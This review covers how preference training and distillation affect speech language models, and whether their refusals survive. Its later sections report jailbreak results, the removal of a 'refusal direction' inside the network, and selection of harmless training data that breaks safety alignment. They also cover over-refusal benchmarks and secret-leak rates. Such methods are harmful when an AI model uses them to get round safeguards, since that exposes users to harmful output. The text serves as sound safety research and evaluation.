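$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

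Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

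DPO (direct preference optimization) aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z$. A standard model of human choices puts the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term with $Z$ cancels in the subtraction, and the loss becomes

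$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO can cause new damage in one way because its loss depends only on how likely the better answer is relative to the worse one. If the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a quarter as likely, the loss falls, but the lost probability goes to other answers that nobody has judged. Ordinary training on the better answers counters this, and *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds it to the DPO loss.

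### Why the reference model can't restore lost abilities

According to *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic text models, the reference model is typically the one that has just finished supervised fine-tuning. For a speech model, that is usually the model after speech adaptation.

In the earlier egg example, the original backbone gives "six" a probability of 0.8 on typed input, and the speech-adapted model gives it 0.6. If the speech-adapted model is the reference, the penalty is zero at 0.6 and applies to recovery as it does to any other change. Moving back to 0.8 produces a divergence of 0.092 nats, the same as the divergence caused by the forgetting it would undo.

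The recovery can come only from the reward. For the odds of "six" against "ten" to rise from 1.5 to 4, the reward for "six" must exceed the reward for "ten" by $\beta\ln(4/1.5)$, or about $0.98\beta$. Preference pairs about cooking times could supply that difference, but pairs about politeness probably wouldn't. The loss also compares the model with its reference only on the training prompts. If those are all spoken, the loss doesn't measure changes in the answers to typed questions.

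A developer could use the original backbone as the reference, but it would have to work from a transcript, without the speaker's tone.

The argument does not apply when the backbone stayed frozen during speech adaptation, because the reference model then still has all its text abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained only the connector during speech adaptation, then used DPO to make the model's answers shorter and easier to listen to. During DPO they also trained some of the backbone's attention and normalisation weights, and the model's score on 36 questions with a written-style marking scheme fell from 3.97 to 3.78 out of 5. When they trained the backbone's top four layers instead, the score fell to 3.61.

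Zhao and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme penalises spoken style, which they were trying to teach, so that drop may not be forgetting. They don't state whether the questions were typed or spoken. On a marking scheme for spoken answers, DPO alone raised the score only from 2.91 to 2.97. When the prompt also asked for spoken style, the trained model scored 3.44 and the untrained one 2.94.

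### DPO in Fun-Audio-Chat and Voxtral

Fun-Audio-Chat added a stage of "multi-task DPO" after merging and the second round of fine-tuning. This stage combined four types of preference pairs. The first type favoured answers that stayed good when the speech was noisy or varied, and used real recordings. The second favoured following spoken instructions, including requests for a certain emotion or style. The third favoured accurate understanding of audio, and the fourth favoured suitable responses to the user's feelings.

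*Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* contains no scores from just before this stage, so outside readers can't tell what it improved or worsened. The report also has no results for typed questions. The full-duplex version, which can listen while it talks, splits from the standard model before DPO. The eight-billion-parameter full-duplex model answered 64.3% of Llama Questions correctly in speech, compared with 78.3% for the finished standard model. But it had extra training and was tested on a different version of the questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of DPO.

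*Voxtral* (2025) describes speech models that Mistral trained with both ordinary DPO and an online version. In online DPO, the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Both methods improved the answers, and the online version worked better. The reward model reads a transcript of the conversation, so it can't reward an answer for suiting the user's tone of voice. The larger Voxtral model performed about as well as its text backbone on five text benchmarks, but Mistral doesn't report those scores before and after DPO.

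### Damage from preferences about whole spoken answers

In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured speech models before and after preference training, but only with spoken questions. They trained VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio on 13,500 spoken instructions using several methods, including a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model answers each prompt several times, a reward model scores the answers, and training makes the above-average ones more likely.

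The question scores in the table are averages over five sets of spoken questions with written answers. The style scores measure, from 1 to 5, how well the model speaks in a suitable or requested manner.

| Training | VITA-Audio, questions | Kimi-Audio, questions | VITA-Audio, style | Kimi-Audio, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 69.1 | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Supervised | 50.7 | 64.9 | 2.59 | 2.71 |
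| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 61.8 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| DPO, text tokens only | 54.4 | – | 2.56 | – |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 69.2 | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| GRPO, text tokens only | 56.2 | – | 2.56 | – |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 47.4 | – | – | – |
| Supervised and GRPO together | 57.6 | 70.8 | 2.91 | 2.90 |

Applying direct preference optimization (DPO) to all tokens badly damaged VITA-Audio. DPO uses one judgement about the whole answer to train every token in it. Most of the speech tokens have little to do with why one answer was better, so their training signal is mostly noise. The automatic judge's judgements also matched those of human raters less closely on sound than on content.

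Applying DPO to the text tokens alone avoided nearly all of the decline in performance on questions. However, VITA-Audio's refusal rate for harmful requests still fell from 94.1% to 71.3%. It fell to 65.0% when DPO covered all tokens.

The best method applied GRPO to the text and supervised training to the whole answer. It gave GRPO more weight when the sampled answers differed clearly in quality and at least one was acceptable. Supervised training always had at least a fifth of the weight, to keep the speech stable. The method raised the question scores by 2.6 and 1.7 points. Every question was spoken, so the results don't show whether the models' answers to typed questions got better or worse.

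### Distilling from a text model on the speech model's own answers

If the aim is to recover lost text abilities, the obvious teacher is a text model. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) uses the original backbone as a frozen teacher on fixed data. Cao and colleagues instead had Qwen3-Omni write its own answers and a text-only Qwen3 model score them, a method known as on-policy distillation. The score for each token $y_t$ is

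$$A(y_t) = \ln \pi_{T}(y_t\mid x_t,\,y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the text teacher, $x_t$ is the written prompt, and $x$ is the same prompt in either spoken or written form. If the teacher considers a token more likely than the speech model does, training raises its probability. The method updates the weights as reinforcement learning does, but it gets a score for every token rather than one for the whole answer.

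Training used about 28,000 prompts. The table shows how far the model fell short of the text teacher, as an average percentage over three benchmarks, and its accuracy on MMAR, a test of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds.

| Training | Shortfall, typed (%) | Shortfall, spoken (%) | MMAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Supervised, on the data set's answers | 17.5 | 22.8 | 60.3 |
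| On-policy, typed and spoken prompts | 1.0 | 3.4 | 69.3 |
| On-policy, typed prompts only | 2.4 | 6.9 | 70.7 |
| On-policy, spoken prompts only | 2.5 | 5.1 | 69.8 |

On-policy distillation removed over four-fifths of the shortfall on typed questions but lowered the MMAR score by two points. Training on spoken prompts alone also improved answers to typed prompts, and training on typed prompts alone improved answers to spoken ones.

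A literature search found no speech study that clearly measures answers to typed questions before and after preference training. The closest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who used distillation rather than preference training.

In distillation, the choice of teacher limits which text abilities the model can recover. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* uses the frozen speech model itself as the teacher, answering only in text. This can bring the model's spoken answers closer to its written ones, but the teacher also lacks any text abilities lost during speech adaptation.

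### Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime step by step

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant Alibaba introduced in September. Its developers start with a Qwen text model they have already adapted to audio, then train it further in four stages.

They first bring the model back toward its source text model by merging the weights the two share. They follow the merging method used for Fun-Audio-Chat but don't give the mixing weight. They then fine-tune the merged model on audio and text instructions.

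In the second stage, the model hears a prompt $x_a$ and writes an answer. At each position $j$, two frozen models receive the answer so far, $y_{<j}$, and supply target probabilities for the next token:

$$q_T(\cdot\mid x_t,\,y_{<j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_a,\,y_{<j})$$

The text teacher $q_T$ takes an equivalent written prompt $x_t$ as input. The audio reference $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the speech model from the start of this stage and takes the recording as input.

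The developers next use GRPO to train specialist models in areas such as empathy, implied meaning and background sounds. In the fourth stage, the main model again generates its own answers to recordings, and the relevant specialists receive the same audio and supply the target probabilities. The finished assistant needs only the main model. Separate GRPO training in simulated businesses teaches it to use tools, with rewards based on whether it leaves the database in the right state.

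The developers don't specify the distillation loss. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss for a related speech recogniser, which estimates $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$ from the student's own tokens. The penalty for each token is $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the student gives "six" and "ten" 0.5 each after hearing the egg question, and the text teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The penalty is 0.13 when the student writes "six" and 0.32 when it writes "ten", so training pushes the student towards "six".

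### Why tone calls for a second teacher

Suppose a user says "Great, a hard yolk" once sincerely and once sarcastically. The text teacher receives the same words both times, so it gives the same targets, such as a probability of 0.9 for "Glad" and 0.1 for "Sorry" as the first word of the reply. A model trained only on those targets learns to ignore the sarcasm. The audio reference can respond to the difference, and might give "Glad" 0.2 and "Sorry" 0.8 for the sarcastic recording.

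Averaging the two losses might not be enough. If training minimises the average divergence from both models, in the form used for the recogniser, the best student has probabilities proportional to $\sqrt{q_T\,q_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. In this example, that student still gives the wrong reply, "Glad", a probability of 0.6. The text teacher therefore needs less weight when tone matters. Alibaba's developers apply this stage where text can represent the relevant information, and rely on supervision from audio where emotion or background sound matters.

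The audio reference has the same limitation as a DPO reference. It can help the model keep its sensitivity to tone but can't add any, because it is a copy of the model. Any new sensitivity has to come from the specialists. The reference also limits recovery when tone is irrelevant. For the egg question, a text teacher that gives "six" a probability of 0.8 and an audio reference that gives it 0.5 would together lead to 0.67.

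### What Alibaba's results show

Compared with version 3.0, the new model improved most at handling conversations and tasks. Its score for following instructions over several spoken turns rose from 47.1 to 52.2, and its success rate on spoken customer-service tasks rose from 78.4% to 82.0%. Its score on EchoMind, a test of empathy, rose from 3.70 to 4.03 out of 5. It responded to background speech in 13% of cases, down from 73%. Scores that were already high barely changed. VoiceBench went from 92.5 to 92.7, and spoken reasoning went from 98.8% to 98.5%.

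The developers identify only one test, MultiChallenge, as having typed questions and written answers. It tests instruction following over several turns, and the assistant's score rose from 52.4 to 53.9. The developers don't give the source text model's score, so we can't tell from this result how much text ability the assistant lost or recovered.

No ablation isolates text retention, and the developers acknowledge that they need controlled comparisons to attribute the changes to the re-anchoring, either round of distillation or the tool training. Their design is a sensible answer to the problem with reference models, but the experiment by Cao and colleagues is still the best evidence that a text teacher restores text abilities.

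### Forgetting under reinforcement and supervised training

Research on text models suggests another reason to train on a model's own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both GRPO and supervised training, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had kept more of their earlier abilities.

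Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task usually has many good answers. Reinforcement learning makes some of the answers a model already gives more likely, so the model ends up near where it started. Supervised training moves it towards the demonstrator's answers, even if they are very different from its own. Divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well in the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$) and very well in a small image-recognition experiment ($R^2 = 0.96$). In the small experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the correct labels were chosen to be closest to the model's existing predictions, so the distance to the targets mattered more than the training algorithm.

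*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that training on demonstrations can cause forgetting even when they are all correct, if the training also teaches their style. This matters for speech because good spoken answers differ in style from those a text model writes.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty for moving away from the reference model helps. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to training on the model's own answers, not to the penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that a vision-language model lost 0.4 points on earlier tasks with GRPO, 4.4 with supervised training, and 2.8 with supervised training plus replay. But in the same study, removing the penalty from GRPO lowered the model's score on a test of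 whether it reports objects that aren't in a picture from 88.5 to 74.2 when it reasoned before answering.

The advantage isn't universal. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that GRPO on legal text reduced abilities by about 4% on average, much the same as DPO. Reinforcement learning may also teach new tasks more slowly, as it did in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), where it preserved more of a model's internal mechanisms.

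The strongest challenge is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which argues that earlier comparisons used poor settings for supervised training. When the researchers lowered the learning rate and batch size while teaching a Qwen model to use tools, it scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on its earlier abilities. In another experiment, well-tuned supervised training taught the model as much as GRPO did, with essentially no forgetting.

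Reinforcement learning also seems a poor way to repair damage from earlier supervised training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), it restored some lost skills but scored barely higher than the best supervised checkpoint. One model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 36% during supervised training, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 37%. VITA-Audio scored lower after supervised training followed by GRPO than after supervised training alone.

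Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised training for speech. Their results agree with most of the text studies, but they tested only spoken questions. Cao and colleagues also tested typed questions, but they used distillation instead of rewards and gave supervised training the same settings as their own method. Joshi and colleagues have shown that those settings can matter a lot, so the 17.5% shortfall after supervised training may overstate how much forgetting such training must cause.

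## Whether refusals and other safety behaviour survive

A speech model can lose safety behaviour in three ways. It may stop refusing harmful typed requests. It may refuse typed requests but answer the same requests when they are spoken. Or it may refuse both at first but stop after further training on harmless data. Recent models refuse plainly harmful requests about as often when they are spoken as when they are typed, but hardly any studies have compared these models with the text models they were built from. Further training on harmless recordings can severely weaken refusals. In the worst reported case, it raised one model's rate of harmful answers to spoken requests from 4.62% to 87.12%.

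### Refusals in writing and in speech

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), an early study, tested five audio models on spoken questions and compared them with their original text backbones on written versions of the same questions. It reports a 45.15% drop in safety. Because both the model and the form of the question changed, the drop combines the effects of forgetting and speech-text mismatch.

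*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with the same harmful requests in writing and in synthetic speech. It also included jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each model refused or redirected to safe help.

| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, spoken | Jailbreak, typed | Jailbreak, spoken |
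|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 22.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 24.3 | 29.4 |

Models trained for speech refuse plain harmful requests almost as often when the requests are spoken as when they are written. Varying the speaker and adding background noise changed the refusal rates in English by less than a percentage point. LLaMA-Omni, which refused 98% of harmful requests in writing and 11% in speech, now looks like an exception among released models.

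The typed scores also limit how much refusal behaviour these models can have lost. The open models refused at least 93.3% of plain typed requests, so even if their backbones refused them all, the net loss is at most 6.7 percentage points. This limit applies only to the finished assistants, because their developers may have damaged refusals at one stage and repaired them at another. The typed refusal rates for jailbreaks are so low that the backbones could have done much better, but the study didn't test the backbones.

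Most of the models resisted jailbreaks better in speech than in text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond more helpfully in text, with longer, more detailed answers. Some jailbreaks may also depend on exact wording that a model recognises less reliably in speech.

Results with real voices are less reassuring. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmful requests and stereotyped claims that volunteers wrote and recorded in five languages, using only the recordings they agreed to release. Each request came in three forms: typed only, typed with a recording of silence or noise, and with the harmful part spoken and a short written follow-up. In the open models, the share of harmful or borderline answers broadly rose in that order. For Voxtral, adding silence or noise to the same typed request raised the share by up to 20%.

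The comparison with silence is cleaner, because the spoken requests also split the text differently. It matters for models that protect their text abilities with a switch. Phi-4-Multimodal leaves its speech LoRA off for typed questions, so it refuses them as the text model would. A silent recording presumably switches the LoRA on, which gives the user the altered model even without speech. Phi-4-Multimodal gave harmful or borderline answers in up to 44% of cases.

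Savoldi and colleagues also separated refusals from answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because of a misunderstanding. Counting only harmful answers would make such a model look safer than it is. The models gave harmful answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other languages. Their text backbones may well have a similar gap, but the study didn't measure it.

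Few developers publish enough to settle such questions. Of 38 speech model releases that Savoldi and colleagues surveyed, 11 documented a safety evaluation.

### Where a spoken refusal comes from

If a model refuses a spoken request, the refusal could depend on something in the speech parts or on the refusal training of the text backbone. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this by removing information from one place at a time. They measured how strongly a model leans towards refusing from its first word:

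$$G = \ln\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \ln\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for starting its answer with token $t$, $R$ contains tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains tokens that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". The difference is the logarithm of the odds of refusing. It averaged 6.85 for Qwen2.5-Omni on harmful spoken requests, or odds of about 940 to 1.

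For each chosen layer, Foo and Lee subtracted the average internal state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $r$. They removed this direction from every internal state $x$ at the layer by replacing $x$ with $x - (x\cdot r)\,r$, rescaled to the original length of $x$. At layer 16 of 28 in the backbone, this lowered $G$ from 6.85 to -0.25, which slightly favours helping. The same operation at the connector's output changed $G$ by only 0.013.

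When the model processed speech, removing a direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. Spoken and typed refusals in this model therefore seem to rely largely on the same part of the network, which is encouraging for any remedy that keeps the backbone intact.

Part of the direction may reflect phrasing, because the harmful requests were natural commands and the harmless ones came from templates. When the harmless requests were also phrased naturally, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79, though it was still far larger than at an early layer. A lower $G$ doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of those from DeSTA2.5, a speech model with a frozen backbone.

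The speech parts still affect how often a model refuses. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 are open audio models with the same backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen2.5-Omni refused 100% of harmful spoken requests and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%. A backbone's refusals evidently don't pass unchanged to every speech model built on it. The two models were also trained differently, so the connector may not be the only cause of the gap.

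### Refusing harmless requests

A model can easily get a high refusal rate by over-refusing, which means refusing requests that have a safe and useful answer. For example, it might refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

Speech adds a new version of the problem, because background sound can make an alarming sentence harmless. For example, a user might ask how to take out a guard quietly, with a video game audible in the background. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful-sounding speech with such backgrounds and uses the same speech alone as the harmful version. In a sample, human raters judged 95.3% of the combined recordings harmless and 92.0% of the speech-only recordings harmful.

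The 12 models tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. Yang and colleagues summarise each model with a score that also counts correct refusals:

$$S = \frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}$$

where $T$ is the share of harmful recordings refused and $O$ is the share of harmless ones refused. Solving for $T$ shows why the over-refusal rate can mislead on its own. Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio had almost the same over-refusal rate, 17.8% and 18.0%, but their scores of 82.8 and 54.8 imply that they refused about 83% and 41% of the harmful recordings. A Gemini 2.5 model also refused about 83% of the harmful ones, at the cost of refusing 66.2% of the harmless ones.

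These figures don't show how much of the over-refusal comes from speech adaptation. A cautious backbone would over-refuse in writing too, and a model that fails to detect the video game in the background has made a listening error. Giving the backbone a transcript and a written description of the background would separate these two causes. A literature search found no study that measured over-refusal in a backbone before and after speech adaptation, in either writing or speech.

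### Risks that depend on the voice

Some safety behaviour requires information that isn't in the words. For example, if a child asks how to use a power drill, the words are harmless but the answer should involve an adult. Wang and colleagues tested models on requests like this after reminding them that the speaker and background might matter.

Most models answered the child as they would answer an adult. Gemini-3-Flash did best, taking account of the child's voice in 49.3% of cases, compared with 0.5% for Qwen3-Omni and none for GPT-4o-Audio. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" after the transcript, text models responded suitably in 92.5% of cases. That figure is only a rough standard, because it takes the safest result from three strong text models, none of which is the backbone of an open speech model in the test. It does show that text training can teach a model to respond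 suitably when it is told in writing that the speaker is a child. A developer who preserved every refusal in the backbone would still have to teach the speech model to respond to such information when it is conveyed only by the voice.

Passwords and account numbers are another partial exception to the good results on refusals. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save such secrets and concluded that protection often weakens in speech. Gemini-3-Pro leaked 23.9% of them in writing and 77.7% in clean speech. However, every open model in the comparison had little protection in writing and leaked slightly less in speech. Qwen3-Omni, for example, leaked 72.6% in writing and 69.5% in speech.

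### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr further trained three finished speech models on harmless recordings, as a company might do to improve its product. They kept the speech encoders frozen and trained the backbones with LoRA. The main data set contained 6,083 spoken factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed.

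The researchers then played each model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and counted the harmful answers. Some training sets were random samples of the factual questions. Others contained the questions whose numerical representations were closest to those of harmful requests, though they seemed ordinary to a person.

| Model | Before training (%) | Random quarter (%) | Random half (%) | Random three-quarters (%) | Highest with selected data (%) |
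|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 | 87.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 | 37.69 |

Training on random samples usually weakened refusals, but much less than training on the worst selections did. The effect also varied irregularly with the amount of data, since Kimi-Audio became slightly safer when trained on half of it but far less safe when trained on three-quarters.

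The 87.12% figure depends heavily on the test requests and the training data. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, the same model gave harmful answers to 26.30%, up from 14.16% before training. Its AdvBench rate was only 0.96% when the selected training recordings had café noise added. After training on selections from two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5-Omni reached at most 1.54% on AdvBench, while Kimi-Audio reached 71.15% with one of them.

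Roh and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one converts sound into backbone inputs. But Kimi-Audio was also trained with ten times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo 3, and for five passes through its data instead of three, which could explain some of its larger losses.

An ordinary ability test could miss this damage. After training that raised Kimi-Audio's AdvBench rate to 65.58%, its score on spoken reasoning questions fell only from 63.7% to 58.4%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose slightly. Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning scores are not very informative, because the questions have two possible answers and it started at 52.5%, close to chance.

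The study starts with models that had already learned speech, so it doesn't measure how many refusals they lost while learning it. At the start, Qwen2.5-Omni gave a harmful answer to only one of 520 requests, which shows that a finished speech model can refuse spoken requests very reliably. All the harmful requests in the test were spoken, so refusals of typed requests may have weakened more or less than these figures suggest.

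### The same questions as text

Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the selected questions, with the same LoRA settings and number of steps, to find out whether audio itself was responsible. The two models moved in opposite directions when trained on the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests.

| Model | Before training (%) | Trained on text (%) | Trained on audio (%) |
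|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 2.12 | 20.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 16.35 | 9.42 |

The researchers think that Audio Flamingo 3's connector maps speech to a region of the backbone's input space that is far from text and that refusal training didn't cover. Training on audio then disturbs refusals of spoken requests, while training on text doesn't. They think speech and text are closer together in Qwen2.5-Omni, so training on either affects the same refusals. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two models that differ in many ways can't establish it.

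The Qwen2.5-Omni result is a warning about replay, because harmless typed questions weakened refusals more than the spoken versions did.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues also measured a refusal signal inside the models. Before the extra training, they subtracted the average internal state on requests the model answered from the average on requests it refused. The signal is how far a new internal state extends along the resulting direction. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the signal was about 186 before training. It fell to about 34 in the audio-trained model with 20.19% harmful answers, and to about 8 in one with 32.12%. Training on text left the signal close to its original level.

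They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer refuse. The evidence for the loss of refusals is better than the evidence that the models still recognise harm. Freezing the encoder keeps the representation of the sound unchanged, but harmful requests are presumably recognised in the backbone, whose weights the training changed. Other models do show a gap between recognising harm and refusing. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash to judge typed English jailbreaks, it labelled 78.4% of them as unsafe, but it refused only 17.4%.

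It is doubtful that the signal measures refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered 40 requests before training, but Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one, so its refusal direction runs from that one request to the average of 519 others. Anything peculiar to that request, such as its topic or length, becomes part of the direction. The signal also doesn't match the model's behaviour in the comparison with text training. It fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and to 42 after text training, yet the text-trained model gave more harmful answers.

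### Two defences

The first defence reverses the data selection and trains on the harmless questions farthest from harmful requests. With this defence, Audio Flamingo 3 gave fewer harmful answers than before training in all 12 comparisons. Measuring distance by meaning worked for Kimi-Audio on AdvBench, but one selection that measured it by sound raised the model's rate of harmful answers to 21.54%.

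It failed for Qwen2.5-Omni, where every selection raised the AdvBench rate, by up to 10.58 points. Selection by meaning also raised the rate on the second collection from 3.41% to at least 17.15%. The two much lower rates listed for selection by sound on that collection, 6.54% and 1.73%, are probably copying errors. They equal the AdvBench figures for the same models, and no whole number of answers out of 939 gives either percentage.

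The second defence needs no training. Roh and colleagues put a written instruction before each request, telling the model to refuse anything illegal, harmful or dangerous. The rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 65.58% to zero for one damaged version of Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On the second collection, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers to nearly 6% of requests. The team didn't try the instruction on the model that had reached 87.12%.

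A model damaged by speech training can evidently still refuse when told to, so much of the ability remains. But the published results for this defence cover only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on those. A developer should therefore test the instruction on harmless requests before relying on it.

### What each remedy should preserve

Freezing the backbone preserves refusals of typed requests under the original prompt, but refusals of spoken requests depend on whether the connector's output triggers them. DeSTA2.5, which has a frozen backbone, refused 87% of the harmful spoken requests in Foo and Lee's tests. They didn't give its backbone the same requests in writing, so the failure to refuse the other 13% could be due to the connector or to the text model. Freezing only the encoder offers no such protection, since all three models in the study by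 Roh and colleagues had frozen encoders.

Replay should preserve refusals if the replayed text contains them, though no controlled speech study appears to have tested this. The mix should also include helpful answers to harmless requests that sound alarming, or the model may learn to refuse anything containing words like "kill".

Merging moves the weights back towards a model that refuses, and even a partial merge might restore refusals. Suppose speech training lowers $G$ from 7 to -1. If $G$ changed in proportion to the weights, merging halfway would bring it back to 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of refusing. Real networks aren't that simple, and a literature search found no refusal rates for a speech model before and after merging. The nearest result is for a different ability, avoiding false claims, on which SpeechCombine still scored 11 points below the cascade.

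Preference training can reduce refusals as well as increase them. VITA-Audio's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points after DPO on general spoken instructions, so this kind of training should probably include safety preference pairs.

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports the largest recent improvement. Attacks spread over several spoken turns succeeded 26.0% of the time in Chinese and 23.5% in English, down from 80.5% and 63.5% for version 3.0. The share of safe responses to single spoken requests rose from 91.8% to 95.0% on an English test and from 83.5% to 90.6% on a Chinese one. In 50 sessions with human attackers, the new version behaved safely in 46 and GPT-Realtime-2 in 48.

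In some of the training tasks for version 3.1, the correct outcome was for the model to refuse, give a reason and leave the customer database unchanged. Those refusals enforce business rules, such as not taking payment details, and may not explain the better resistance to harmful requests. The developers didn't test a model trained without these tasks, and they give no refusal rates for the text model they started from.
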